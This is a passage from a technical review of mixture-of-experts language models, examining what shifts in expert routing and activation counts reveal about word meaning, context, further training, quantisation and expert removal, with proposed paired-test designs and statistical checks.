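Olson and colleagues tested whether routers respond to a word's meaning or only to the word itself. They took 1,000 sentence pairs from WiC, a benchmark in which the two sentences share a word, used in either the same sense or different senses. For each sentence, they prompted the model to define the word in context, ending the prompt with the start of an answer that repeated the word. They compared the experts selected for the two sentences in each layer, using κ to correct for chance.

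In all six models, pairs with the same sense shared more experts than pairs with different senses (p < 0.001), but the effect is small. Averaged over layers, κ differs between the two kinds of pair by at most about 0.06 in any model. The table shows what a difference of 0.06 would amount to.

| Model | Routed experts, selected / total | Range of κ across layers (approx.) | Extra shared experts per 100 pairs if κ rises by 0.06 |
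|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 / 256 | 0.4–0.8 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 64 | 0.4–0.8 | 33 |
| Mixtral-8x7B and 8x22B | 2 / 8 | 0.7–1.0 | 9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 / 16 | 0.4–1.0 | 6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1 / 128 | 0.4–1.0 | 6 |

Most of the routing therefore stays the same when only the sense changes. The difference was largest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1, and smaller towards the first and last layers. The Llama models, which select one routed expert per token, gave much noisier curves. Larger models generally showed a stronger effect, though Llama-4-Scout was an exception. Size can't be established as the cause, because the comparison covers only six models, which also differ in training and number of experts.

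Sentences that use a word in the same sense often share other words. In the paper's illustration, both same-sense sentences use "carry" with "your camping gear", whereas the contrasting sentence is "sound carries well over water". Some of the extra overlap in expert activations could therefore come from the shared words rather than the shared sense.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the sentence and replacing one word. In "My last show was glorious!", for example, "glorious" might be replaced with "splendid", which has an equivalent meaning, or "notable", which has a different one. In all six models, the equivalent word shared more experts with the original than the different word did (p < 0.0001). The surrounding words are identical, so they can't explain this result. The replacements may still differ in other ways, such as how common they are. One of the paper's examples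 replaces "forgive" with "absolve" or "efface", and "efface" is rare.

Olson and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little routing by meaning because their models had only 8 to 32 experts per layer. But they also found the effect in Mixtral, which has only eight. A likelier reason is that comparing controlled pairs is a more sensitive test. Nine extra shared experts in 100 pairs would not show up in a chart of whole text collections.

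### New surroundings and scrambled order

Wang and colleagues placed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about coding, and compared which experts it activated in gpt-oss-20b. Most were the same in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. They suspect that *OpenMoE* found routing to be independent of context because its model had not been trained for long enough. Their two examples show that context can change how this model routes a word, but not how often it does.

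They also shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts, which changed the order but kept the vocabulary the same. The router's confidence, measured as the highest softmax probability it gave to any expert, fell on average. The researchers attribute this to the hidden states of scrambled text matching the directions the router is sensitive to less closely, which makes the experts' scores more alike.

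The router's confidence can fall without changing which experts it selects. In the toy layer from the first section, the scores were 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, and the top probability was 0.61. Halving all four scores lowers it to 0.43, but the router still selects experts 1 and 3. A study of scrambled text should therefore report both confidence and activation frequency.

### Prompts that match and answers that diverge

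Many studies log routing only while the model reads the prompt, so they can miss shifts that appear during the answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a sparse chat model, three kinds of paired request: different concepts explained in the same style, one concept explained in plain or mathematical language, and competition problems to be solved in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. During the answers, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt alone did not predict which would happen.

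Similar expert activations across the paired prompts would be expected if the prompts shared most of their wording. If two 100-token prompts differ in only five tokens, those five would barely affect a count over the whole prompt. The divergence during the answers is also hard to interpret, because it could come from the difference in the prompts or from the different words the model writes in each answer. One could separate these influences by feeding the model the same fixed answer after each prompt. Any remaining shift would then have to come from the prompt.

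Repetition alone can also change expert use. When Wang and colleagues repeated unrelated texts up to 12 times within the input, the models routed them to increasingly similar experts, even in models that had initially used different experts for each text. Repeating a text strengthens the direction that all its hidden states share. A researcher comparing a short prompt with a long, repetitive one could easily mistake this effect for a response to the subject.

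### Does the same problem use the same experts?

Wang and colleagues tested whether solutions to the same mathematical problem activate similar experts, regardless of which model wrote them. They used solutions that 60 reasoning models had written for 30 competition problems, and ran them through three sparse models. For each solution and layer, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections and computed the Jaccard overlap between sets.

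| Writer of the two solutions | Problem | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Same | Well above 60% |
| Different models | Same | About 60% |
| Same model | Different | About 60% |

The abstract presents this as evidence that expert use is hard for humans to interpret. But the first and last rows show that the problem matters, since changing it while keeping the writer lowers the overlap. Changing the writer lowers it about as much, perhaps because models differ in style, notation and length. The comparison leaves out pairs in which both the writer and the problem differ. If those pairs overlapped by only 45%, sharing a problem would raise the overlap between two writers' solutions.

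The 60% overlap is also hard to judge without knowing how large the sets were. Two random sets that each contain half of a layer's experts have a Jaccard overlap of about 33%. If each contains three-quarters of the experts, the overlap expected by chance is already 60%.

### Supplying or withholding a document

A chatbot often receives retrieved documents along with a question, and researchers have looked for experts that help it use them. In *Unveiling and Consulting Core Experts in Retrieval-Augmented MoE-based LLMs*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2024) gave two Mixtral models the same questions with and without documents, padding the prompts without documents to the same length. They recorded which experts were active at the end of each prompt. Some were clearly more active in one condition, and the researchers called those that were more active with documents "in-context experts".

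Padding equalises the length but replaces a readable document with meaningless tokens, so the experts may be responding to the presence of ordinary prose. An unrelated document of the same length would be a better control. Another of the paper's experiments makes that comparison, testing documents that contain the answer against unrelated ones, and also against "distracting" ones that are on the right subject but lack the answer. Using activation differences estimated from 50 examples, the kind of document Mixtral-8x22B had received could be identified from its routing record in 91% of cases when the alternative was unrelated and 71% when it was distracting, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the signal thus seems to come from whether the document is on the right subject, but some remains when both documents are.

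The in-context experts were not especially important for the answers. When Zhou and colleagues inhibited them in Mixtral-8x7B, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 89.3% to 87.0%. Inhibiting random experts instead lowered it to 83.0%.

In *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that load balancing prevents the original router from choosing the experts that use context best, so counting its choices will miss them. They trained only the router on questions that come with a passage, then labelled the experts it selected most often "context-faithful". After this training, OLMoE's share of exactly correct answers on NQ-Swap, a benchmark with counterfactual passages, rose from 28.1% to 76.4%. The other weights were unchanged, so the model already contained what it needed to answer from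 the passage.

The "context-dependence ratio" that Bai and colleagues use to pick the experts is activation frequency on these tasks divided by *k*, which doesn't establish that the experts depend on context. They never withhold the passage, so an expert that the tuned router uses for every question, with or without a passage, would also qualify. Training may also have taught the router the expected answer format. On another benchmark, SQuAD, the untuned OLMoE answered 26.6% of questions exactly right but scored 49.4 on a measure that gives credit for matching words, so it often had part of the answer and phrased it differently. Running the tuned model on the same questions without their passages would show which experts depend on context.

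### Changes that should not matter

Interpreting a shift in activation counts requires knowing how far the counts move after an irrelevant change. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) added small random noise to a model's input and found that the expert selections changed easily. They then trained routers that model uncertainty in their scores or selections, which made routing 38% more stable under noise. Such noise carries no information about topic or style, so a test with ordinary text needs to find a shift larger than noise can produce before attributing it to either.

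Typing errors used to test robustness can change the property a task measures. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) reports tests of small sparse text classifiers on sentences with adjacent words swapped. With six of eight experts active, one swap lowered the score by 0.07 on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and by less than 0.02 on three other tasks. Swapping words can make a sentence ungrammatical, so an edit that is noise in another task is a meaningful change in CoLA. The experiment measured accuracy, not routing, so the small drops on the other tasks don't show whether the active experts changed.

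Differences in prompt length can also mislead. Shorthill, an independent developer, found a correlation of 0.84 between the router's entropy and prompt complexity across 168 prompts, but entropy correlated more strongly with the number of tokens, at 0.88. When Shorthill used only the last token of each prompt, the correlation with complexity fell to 0.02, which invalidated ten experiments.

### Designing a paired test

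1. Write matched pairs that differ only in the property of interest. Check with the model's own tokenizer that both versions have the same number of tokens.
2. For each pair, add a control version that changes the wording about as much but leaves the property alone. Also run the original a second time, unchanged.
3. Log all versions with the same software and precision. Analyse the tokens before, at and after the change separately.
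4. For every expert, compute the shift within each pair, then average over pairs.
5. Resample whole pairs to obtain intervals. If several pairs come from one template or story, resample the whole family.
6. Correct for the number of experts tested, and confirm the survivors on new pairs.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) illustrates the second and fifth steps, although it studies decisions rather than routing. A language model rewrote 285 prompts, and 262 of the rewrites passed checks for equal meaning, preserved constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. The researchers read 50 of these themselves. They computed their intervals by resampling the 34 prompt families.

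The controls can change the conclusion. Suppose an expert is active for 12% of tokens in the original prompts and 15% in the changed ones. If rerunning the original prompts gives 12.1%, rounding errors explain almost none of the difference. But if rewording the prompts without changing the property being tested gives 14%, rewording alone may account for two of the three percentage points, leaving one for the property.

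The 5% threshold has to be stricter, because it lets about 51 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of experts, which gives 0.00005. If the change had no effect, each pair's shift would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the probability of ten pairs all shifting the same way would be 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002. This is above the corrected threshold, so no expert could pass this test with ten pairs, however large its shift, and at least 16 pairs are needed.

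A better method tests all experts together using the same idea. A program flips the signs of a random selection of pairs, recomputes every expert's average shift in units of its standard error, and records the largest. After several thousand repetitions, an expert passes if its real shift, in the same units, exceeds 95% of these maxima. Each flip applies to all experts at once, so the method accounts for their frequencies rising and falling together.

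### What a reliable shift can mean

Suppose a researcher adds typing errors to five words in each 50-token prompt, and one expert's activation frequency rises from 10% to 22.5%. The expert could be responding to careless writing, or to the fragments that misspelled words split into. If each of the five words goes from one token to three, the prompt has 60 tokens, of which 15 are fragments. An expert that is active for 60% of fragments and 10% of whole words would then be active for (15 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.1)/60 = 22.5% of tokens. The researcher could test this explanation by replacing the five words with correctly spelled rare ones that also split into three tokens. If the frequency still rose to 22.5%, the expert would be responding to fragments, a surface feature that accompanies the errors.

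The shift may also originate in an earlier layer. A misspelled word might be sent to a different expert in layer 3, whose output changes the hidden state and therefore which experts are selected in layer 12. To check, one can copy layer 3's output from the original run into the changed run, matching tokens by position, which requires both inputs to have the same number of tokens. If the shift in layer 12 disappears, it depended on the change in layer 3's output.

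An expert can drop out of the selection even if its own score stays the same, because the changed input can raise another expert's score enough to displace it. Logging the scores as well as the selections shows which expert's score changed.

### Why no shift does not mean no response

A property can reach an expert without affecting the router. Ye and colleagues showed that part of the hidden state has no influence on the router's scores but still reaches the selected experts. In the two-expert example from the previous section, the hidden states (2, 1) and (2, −5) both go to expert 1 because the router uses only the first number. If one of the expert's neurons returns the second number when it is positive and zero otherwise, it returns 1 for the first token and 0 for the second token, so the expert responds to the difference even though its activation frequency stays the same.

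Changing the input may also change the router's scores without changing which experts it selects. If an expert's score falls from 3.0 to 2.0 while the lowest selected score is 1.3, the expert remains active, and only its routing weight changes. Opposite shifts can also cancel out. An expert that gains ten points on questions and loses ten on statements shows no average shift in a sample with equal numbers of tokens from both.

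Finally, the sample may be too small to detect a shift. An estimate of zero with an interval from −4 to +4 percentage points is compatible with a rise of three points. For an average OLMoE expert, that rise would mean processing about a quarter more tokens.

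## What do activation shifts reveal when the model is changed?

Researchers also compare routing between two versions of a model, for example before and after further training. If an expert's activation frequency differs between them, the cause may be a change in the router's weights, a change in the hidden states it receives, or a difference in the text the two versions generated.

Running both versions on the same saved text rules out the last cause, but the other two are harder to separate. Keeping the router fixed does not keep the routing fixed. For example, ElKady and colleagues froze the router of a 35-billion-parameter model and trained only its attention steps. That changes the hidden states, so tokens can still end up at different experts. (The researchers logged the routing only before this training, so they don't show how much it moved.)

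### A test that separates the causes

In an invented example, an expert is active for 10% of tokens when the old model writes answers and 24% when the new model writes its own. When the new model reads the old model's answers, the expert is active for 18% of tokens. The change of model therefore accounts for eight of the 14 points, and the change of text for the other six.

Crossing the two models' routers and hidden states divides up the remaining eight points.

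1. Run both models on the same text and save the vectors that each router reads, after any rescaling.
2. Apply the old router to the new model's vectors, and the new router to the old model's vectors. If the model balances its experts with biases, move them together with their router.
3. Compute the expert's activation frequency for all four combinations.

The second step needs only a matrix multiplication per layer, because the vectors are already saved.

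| Hidden states | Router | Activation frequency (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10% |
| Old | New | 12% |
| New | Old | 15% |
| New | New | 18% |

Replacing the router adds two points with the old hidden states and three with the new ones, an average of 2.5. Replacing the hidden states adds five points with the old router and six with the new one, an average of 5.5. Most of the shift in this example therefore comes from the hidden states.

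The test works only for closely related models. Suppose the old hidden state is (2, 1) and the router vectors are (1, 0) for expert 1 and (0, 1) for expert 2, so the token goes to expert 1. If training swaps the two coordinates everywhere, the hidden state becomes (1, 2) and the router vectors become (0, 1) for expert 1 and (1, 0) for expert 2. The token still goes to expert 1. But pairing the old hidden state with the new router, or the new hidden state with the old router, sends it to expert 2. The test would therefore show two large effects even though the routing didn't change.

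### How early routing settles in pretraining

OLMoE's checkpoints make it possible to compare which experts the model selects for the same text throughout pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues found that after about 1% of pretraining, up to 60% of the experts selected for a token matched those selected at the end, and after 40% of pretraining, up to 80% did. Corrected for chance, these values are about 0.54 and 0.77. The first layer settled much more slowly than the others.

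Most of the model's learning happens after that first 1%, and the experts' weights keep changing throughout. So even if a token goes to the same expert early and late in training, that expert can process it differently.

### Further training in Hebrew

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) compares routing on 1,300 parallel Hebrew and English passages, mostly from TED talks. It tests two base models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, and versions trained further on text that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. Every version read the same passages, so differences in generated text can't explain the results.

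Their Language Specificity Index compares an expert's average router probability *a* in the two languages:

LSI = (*a* for Hebrew − *a* for English) / (*a* for Hebrew + *a* for English)

The index runs from −1 for an expert used only for English to +1 for one used only for Hebrew. The researchers call an expert language-specific if its index is above 0.1 or below −0.1, which means its average probability is at least 22% higher in one language than in the other.

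| Model | Leaning to Hebrew | Leaning to English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 21.9% | 34.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen, continued pretraining | 17.2% | 14.8% | 32.0% |
| Nemotron, base | 14.1% | 12.5% | 26.6% |
| Nemotron, fine-tuning on example answers | 1.6% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron, continued pretraining | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

These are percentages of expert numbers, not of the models' individual experts. Bar Joseph and colleagues average the index for each expert number over all layers, which mixes unrelated experts. If expert 7 scores +0.6 in one layer and −0.6 in another, the average is zero and both count as shared. Counting the experts in each layer separately would avoid this.

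A measure without this flaw also shows that the models came to use more similar experts for Hebrew and English. The cosine similarity between Hebrew and English expert use, computed within each layer and then averaged, rose in Nemotron from 0.82 to 0.93 after fine-tuning and to 0.96 after continued pretraining. It also rose in Qwen, from 0.72.

The base models also concentrated Hebrew on fewer experts in their last layers. After continued pretraining, Hebrew used the experts more evenly than English did in most layers, though a smaller drop in evenness remained in Qwen's last layers. The base Qwen model concentrated Japanese in a similar way. Continued pretraining on Japanese largely removed this concentration, while a version that another team had only fine-tuned on examples matched the base model in the deepest layers. The two Japanese versions also differ in their training data, so the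 training method may not explain the difference.

The researchers suggest that limited exposure to Hebrew caused the concentration and that more Hebrew text corrected it. But the further training also included a load-balancing penalty, and in a test run without it, the routing stayed closer to the base model's. Some of the shift may therefore come from balancing rather than from learning Hebrew. Crossing the routers and hidden states would not separate these two causes, since the penalty can change both components.

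### Reasoning training

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the *DBES* metrics, compared the Instruct version of Qwen3-30B, which answers directly, with the Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning first. The Thinking version used its experts less evenly in eight of nine question sets. On medical questions, its concentration score was 1.09, against 0.90 for Instruct. The difference was most striking in the final layers, where the Thinking version's concentration rose sharply, especially for medicine. The researchers call this rise a "Terminal Surge" and infer that the last layers act as a specialised reasoning engine.

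However, they logged the routing while each model wrote its own answer, so the models were processing different text. They also stopped the answers at 1,024 tokens, and the Thinking version probably used many of those tokens for reasoning. If it reasons in similar phrases about every subject, its expert use should become more concentrated within each domain and more alike between domains. Domain isolation fell in seven of the nine question sets, including a drop from 0.54 to 0.41 in one of the two code sets, which fits this explanation.

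Running both versions on both sets of saved answers would show whether the surge comes from the model itself or from the text it generated. Even then, the test would compare two finished versions, not one model before and after reasoning training.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the experts selected for the same answer before and after a single reinforcement-learning update to a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. About 10% of the active experts differed, or roughly 38 of the 384 selections per token.

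This is a surprisingly large change for one update, but the paper gives no comparable figure for an unchanged model. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a figure is needed because the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them can select different experts even with identical weights. In that paper's experiments, the generating program used 8-bit numbers and the training program used 16-bit ones. Training may also have updated the model several times since it wrote an answer. A comparison between a generation log and a training log therefore mixes the effects of numerical differences and learning.

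One remedy is to replay the recorded selections, as the developers of ZAYA1-8B did. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) keeps the experts chosen during generation but computes their weights from the training program's scores. *Relax* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, reports that replay reduced the mismatch in token probabilities between the two programs by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Different expert choices therefore caused a substantial part of the mismatch, but not most of it.

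Jin and colleagues instead discard answers whose routing has drifted too far. They compute each expert's share of the selections over an answer, under the generating model and under the current one. The drift score is

D = average over layers of ½ Σ |old share − new share|, summed over all experts

This score misses changes that cancel out. If one token moves from expert 1 to expert 2 and another moves the opposite way, the shares stay the same and the score is zero. Comparing the selections token by token, as Zheng and colleagues do, detects such swaps.

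When generation and training ran in parallel, discarding the 8% of answers with the highest drift raised the average peak score on two mathematics competitions by 5.5 points. The experiments had no run with 8% discarded at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on measuring drift.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. It suits a before-and-after comparison because it involves no training and the same prompts can go through both versions. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for three models, using 100 exam-style prompts. Repeated runs at the same precision gave identical results, so rounding noise between runs can't explain the shifts.

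| Model | Experts replaced per token and layer, 8-bit | 4-bit | Share of selections replaced, 4-bit | Rise in loss, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.15 of 6 | 0.47 of 6 | 7.8% | 0.025 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.22 of 8 | 0.53 of 8 | 6.6% | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.32 of 8 | 0.80 of 8 | 10.0% | 0.058 |

The 10% figure for Qwen3 matches what Zheng and colleagues report for one reinforcement-learning update to a related model. The texts and model versions differ, but the match suggests that a change of this size can occur without any learning. In OLMoE, nearly all the replacements were between the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts, whose scores are often almost tied.

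Sakthivel and colleagues also ran part of the crossing test. When they quantised OLMoE to 4 bits but left its routers at full precision, routing drift (1 minus the Jaccard overlap) fell by only 20%, from 0.114 to 0.091. About four-fifths of the drift therefore came from changed hidden states. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the software never quantised the routers, so changed hidden states must account for all of the drift. They did not test the quantised router with the original hidden states, which would show whether the two effects add up.

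Another experiment tested whether the changed selections harm the model by forcing the full-precision OLMoE to use the experts its 4-bit version selected. The loss rose by 0.0023, compared with 0.0866 for the 4-bit model, so the new selections alone reproduced only 2.7% of the increase. Replaying the full-precision model's own selections left the loss unchanged, so the replay procedure did not cause the rise.

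Across 16 quantisation settings, drift nevertheless had a correlation of 0.91 with the rise in loss. Coarser rounding increases both, so drift can be a good indicator of damage even if it causes little of it.

The paper's conclusion that the experts are "substitutable rather than specialized" goes beyond its evidence, which comes mostly from swaps between two experts that the router scored almost equally. Replacing the top-ranked expert could be far more harmful.

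### What happens downstream when an expert is removed

Removing an expert can change the routing in its own layer or only in later ones, depending on the method. If a researcher sets the expert's output to zero, the router still selects it and the counts in that layer stay the same. If the researcher stops the router from selecting it, the next-ranked expert takes its place and the counts in that layer change.

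Both methods alter the hidden state that later routers receive. As a hypothetical example, suppose the eighth-ranked expert in a later layer scores 0.10 higher than the ninth, and the removed contribution had increased this difference by 0.15. Without that contribution, the ninth expert scores 0.05 higher, so the router selects it instead. Its output then affects the routers in subsequent layers.

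In the quantisation study, Sakthivel and colleagues quantised only the first two of OLMoE's 16 layers and measured a drift of 0.063, more than half the drift from quantising all 16. If that figure is an average over all layers, and the other 14 did not drift at all, the first two would have to average 0.50. That is over four times the average for the fully quantised model, so most of the re-routing almost certainly happened in the 14 layers that were not quantised.

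Engmann and colleagues zeroed one active expert and measured how far the hidden state moved, which they call a redistribution analysis. In OLMoE, the average distance grew from 0.004 in the first layer to 0.170 in the last, and in Qwen1.5-MoE it grew from 0.011 to 0.440. These are absolute distances, and hidden states also usually grow longer with depth, so the effect on the rescaled vectors that routers receive may grow much less.

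Experts with larger routing weights tended to cause larger displacements, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 in Qwen1.5-MoE. The correlation between displacement and a quantity called "relative compensation" was 0.08 in the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the later layers tested. In OLMoE, this correlation became stronger only in the last layer. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the contributions of OLMoE's experts reach the model's output only at the end.

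But the paper doesn't define relative compensation, and the analysis doesn't record which experts the later routers choose. The analysis therefore can't show whether other experts take over the removed expert's work. A small effect on the output could also mean that the expert contributed little.

Replaying the original selections in all later layers would help distinguish these cases. For example, if removing an expert raises the loss by 0.05 with free routing in later layers and by 0.08 under replay, re-routing has offset 0.03 of the increase. If the loss rises by only 0.03 under replay, re-routing has added 0.02. Even under replay, the later experts receive altered inputs and may compensate without any change in the counts.

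### Why a shift doesn't show where a skill is

If training improves a skill and makes an expert more active, the skill has not necessarily moved into that expert, because the expert's own weights may hardly have changed. Bai and colleagues, for instance, greatly improved OLMoE's answers based on supplied passages by training only its router.

Some shifts don't change the model's output. Jin and colleagues give the example of two experts that produce the same output for a token and receive the same routing weight. Replacing one with the other changes the activation counts but not the model's predictions.

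The Hebrew study shows that routing and ability can be only loosely connected. Continued pretraining shifted routing in both Nemotron and Qwen towards experts shared by the two languages, but Nemotron's score on questions about Israeli general knowledge rose from 58.1 to 72.1, while Qwen's fell from 61.0 to 58.1.

A more direct test is to restore one expert's old weights, leave the rest of the trained model unchanged and measure the skill again. Suppose training raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, and restoring the expert's old weights lowers it to 66%. That would be good evidence that the expert had learned something important for the skill, provided accuracy stayed near 70% when the same was done to other, equally active experts. If restoring their old weights also lowered accuracy to 66%, the first expert would be no more important than the others, however much its activation frequency had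 risen.

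## Do activation counts predict what happens when an expert is removed?

An expert that is active for many tokens has more chances to affect a model's output than one that is rarely active, so activation counts help predict how much damage removing an expert does over a long text. They give very little information about how much a particular token depends on a particular expert, and we can't use them to explain why removing three experts out of thousands can severely damage a model.

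Developers care about this question because sparse models take up a lot of memory. To shrink a model by pruning, they often rank its experts by a routing statistic, delete the lowest-ranked ones and train the model a little more to recover the lost performance. This works best if removing the lowest-ranked experts does little harm to performance.

### Comparing two experts at the same token

In June 2026, Engmann and colleagues published an audit of four such statistics. Their test compares two experts that are active for the same token.

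1. Pick a token and list its active experts in one layer.
2. Set the output of the expert with the highest statistic to zero for this token only, and record how much the loss on the next token rises.
3. Restore that expert and do the same with the expert that has the lowest statistic.
4. Subtract the second rise from the first.

Suppose the statistic is activation frequency, and two of a token's active experts have frequencies of 30% and 6%. If removing the first raises the token's loss by 0.03 and removing the second raises it by 0.01, the difference is +0.02. Both increases are measured on the same token, so the token's difficulty can't explain the difference. If frequent experts mattered more, these differences would be reliably positive.

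The researchers tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which selects four of 60 routed experts in each of 24 layers. They left shared experts running. They evaluated four statistics at five layers in each model, which gives 60 combinations, or cells. Each cell uses 200 token positions from Wikipedia articles.

The effect size in each cell is Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at 59% of positions.

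A cell had to pass two significance tests. The first was a t-test on the average difference, with a threshold of 0.0025 to correct for testing 20 cells per model. The second was a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, so a few extreme tokens have less influence.

### Sixty cells without a reliable effect

No cell passed both tests, and every d was below 0.23. The standard deviation of activations in Qwen's last layer came closest to passing both, with a d of 0.222. It passed the t-test (p = 0.002), but its Wilcoxon result was much weaker (p = 0.036), so the researchers classed it as noise.

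The last three columns of this table pool the published values for each statistic over all layers and models. The intervals assume that the cells are independent, which is doubtful because they share a source of text.

| Statistic | Positive cells, of 15 | Average d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 10 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Mean routing weight when active | 8 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
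| Size of activations (norm) | 14 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of activations | 12 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

The sign for the activation norm is positive in 14 of its 15 cells, although Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent across layers for every statistic, as they would be if nothing had an effect. The two statistics based on the experts' activations may therefore have a small real effect, while the evidence for the two based on the router is weaker. But a statistic with a d of 0.06 would identify the more important expert at only about 52% of positions, so it would be nearly useless for choosing between two experts.

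The test could easily miss effects of this size. With 200 positions, each confidence interval extends about 0.14 either way, and the corrected t-test would detect even a true d of 0.2 only about 40% of the time. Detecting a d of 0.065 80% of the time would take about 3,500 positions per cell. Activation frequency in DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a good candidate for a larger test, because its d rose from −0.04 in the lowest layer tested to 0.16 and 0.14 in the last two.

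The researchers acknowledge the wide intervals and don't claim that the effects are exactly zero. To show that their method can detect a signal, they repeated the test using each expert's routing weight for the token in question instead of a statistic averaged over a whole text. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the expert with the highest weight did more damage than removing the one with the lowest (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). They found no reliable effect in the other layers and models.

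This comparison is weaker than it looks. Its d of 0.231 is almost the same as the 0.222 that the researchers rejected. Its Wilcoxon result (p = 0.019) also misses the corrected threshold for this experiment, which was 0.01 because there were only five cells per model. If the researchers reject the Qwen result for its Wilcoxon value, they should reject this one too. Even if the effect is real, a token's own routing weight is available only once the model has processed the token up to that layer, so a developer can't use it to choose in advance which experts to delete.

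### Removing seven of eight active experts

Engmann and colleagues also removed several of OLMoE's eight active experts at once, starting with the one with the highest routing weight. They measured the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms, so a rise of *x* nats multiplies the probability of the correct next token by e⁻ˣ. The table shows the average rise in loss over 500 positions.

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
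|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

The six layers tested also included layers 1 and 8. In all of them except the last layer, removing seven experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average. A rise of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by 8%, and a rise of 0.431 nats lowers it by 35%.

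Removing an expert barely changed the loss on most tokens, even in the last layer, where the median rise was below 0.02 nats. The average is high because the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats on the worst-affected 5% of tokens, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about a fourteenth of its original value or less. An average over 200 positions depends heavily on how many such tokens are in the sample.

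The researchers conclude that the earlier layers are so redundant that the model can lose most of their active experts without much harm. They argue that pruning methods succeed because removing nearly any expert from these layers is harmless, so the statistic used to choose which ones to remove hardly matters.

The experts may be redundant because the layer's whole contribution at that position has little effect on the next token. This is likelier than the experts duplicating one another. The expert that remains has the lowest routing weight of the eight, and OLMoE doesn't increase that weight when the others are removed, so it can hardly supply the contribution of all eight.

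An expert may also affect later tokens, which the audit doesn't measure. An expert in an early layer might add information about a person to the hidden state of that person's name, and attention might retrieve it 50 tokens later. The test would record no loss from removing this expert. No attention step follows the last layer, so an expert there can affect only the next-token prediction, and the test captures its full effect. This could help explain why removing an expert has a much larger measured effect in OLMoE's last layer.

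Engmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to single tokens in models with many small experts. Their audit doesn't show that pruning fails, since pruning removes experts for every token at once and usually includes further training. They also leave open whether the statistics work better in models with a few large experts, such as Mixtral.

### From one token to a whole text

The audit compares only experts that are active for the same token. That rules out the most obvious way in which frequency matters, which is the number of tokens a removal affects. Ignoring effects on later tokens, one can estimate the damage over a whole text as

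rise in average loss = activation frequency × average rise for tokens where the expert is active

If two experts each lower the loss by 0.02 nats whenever they are active, but one is active for 30% of tokens and the other for 3%, removing the first raises the average loss by 0.006 nats per token and removing the second raises it by 0.0006. The total damage is proportional to frequency here, although frequency doesn't predict the damage on individual tokens. The audit's result is therefore compatible with pruning by frequency. If the harm per active token is unrelated to frequency, removing the least-used experts does the least damage on average.

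*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* illustrates that the effect of removing an expert depends on how often the router selects it, not only on what the expert does. Each expert in the paper's small model has a single neuron, so it can add only one direction to the hidden state. The researchers labelled experts by the words this direction makes more likely, then blocked one expert at a time. Blocking an expert for time words lowered the probability of such words by 34%, and blocking one for place names lowered theirs by 23%. But blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts.

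In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained an even simpler model, with one layer and four experts, to add 7 to three-digit numbers. The model works from the ones digit upwards, so each output digit requires adding 7, adding 1 for a carry or copying the digit. In one training run, one expert received 88% of the tokens that required adding 7, and another received 87% of those that required adding 1.

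The researchers then removed the expert that handled most of the +7 tokens. Averaged over five training runs of this version of the model, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points on +7 and by only 6 on +1. This is one of the clearest cases in which an activation count correctly predicts which ability removing an expert will damage.

However, part of the selectivity follows from the design. The router selects one expert per token and no layer comes afterwards, so removing an expert can harm only the tokens it would have processed. If an expert receives 10% of the +1 tokens, removing it can't lower accuracy on +1 by more than 10 percentage points. In a deep model, damage can spread to tokens that the expert never processed.

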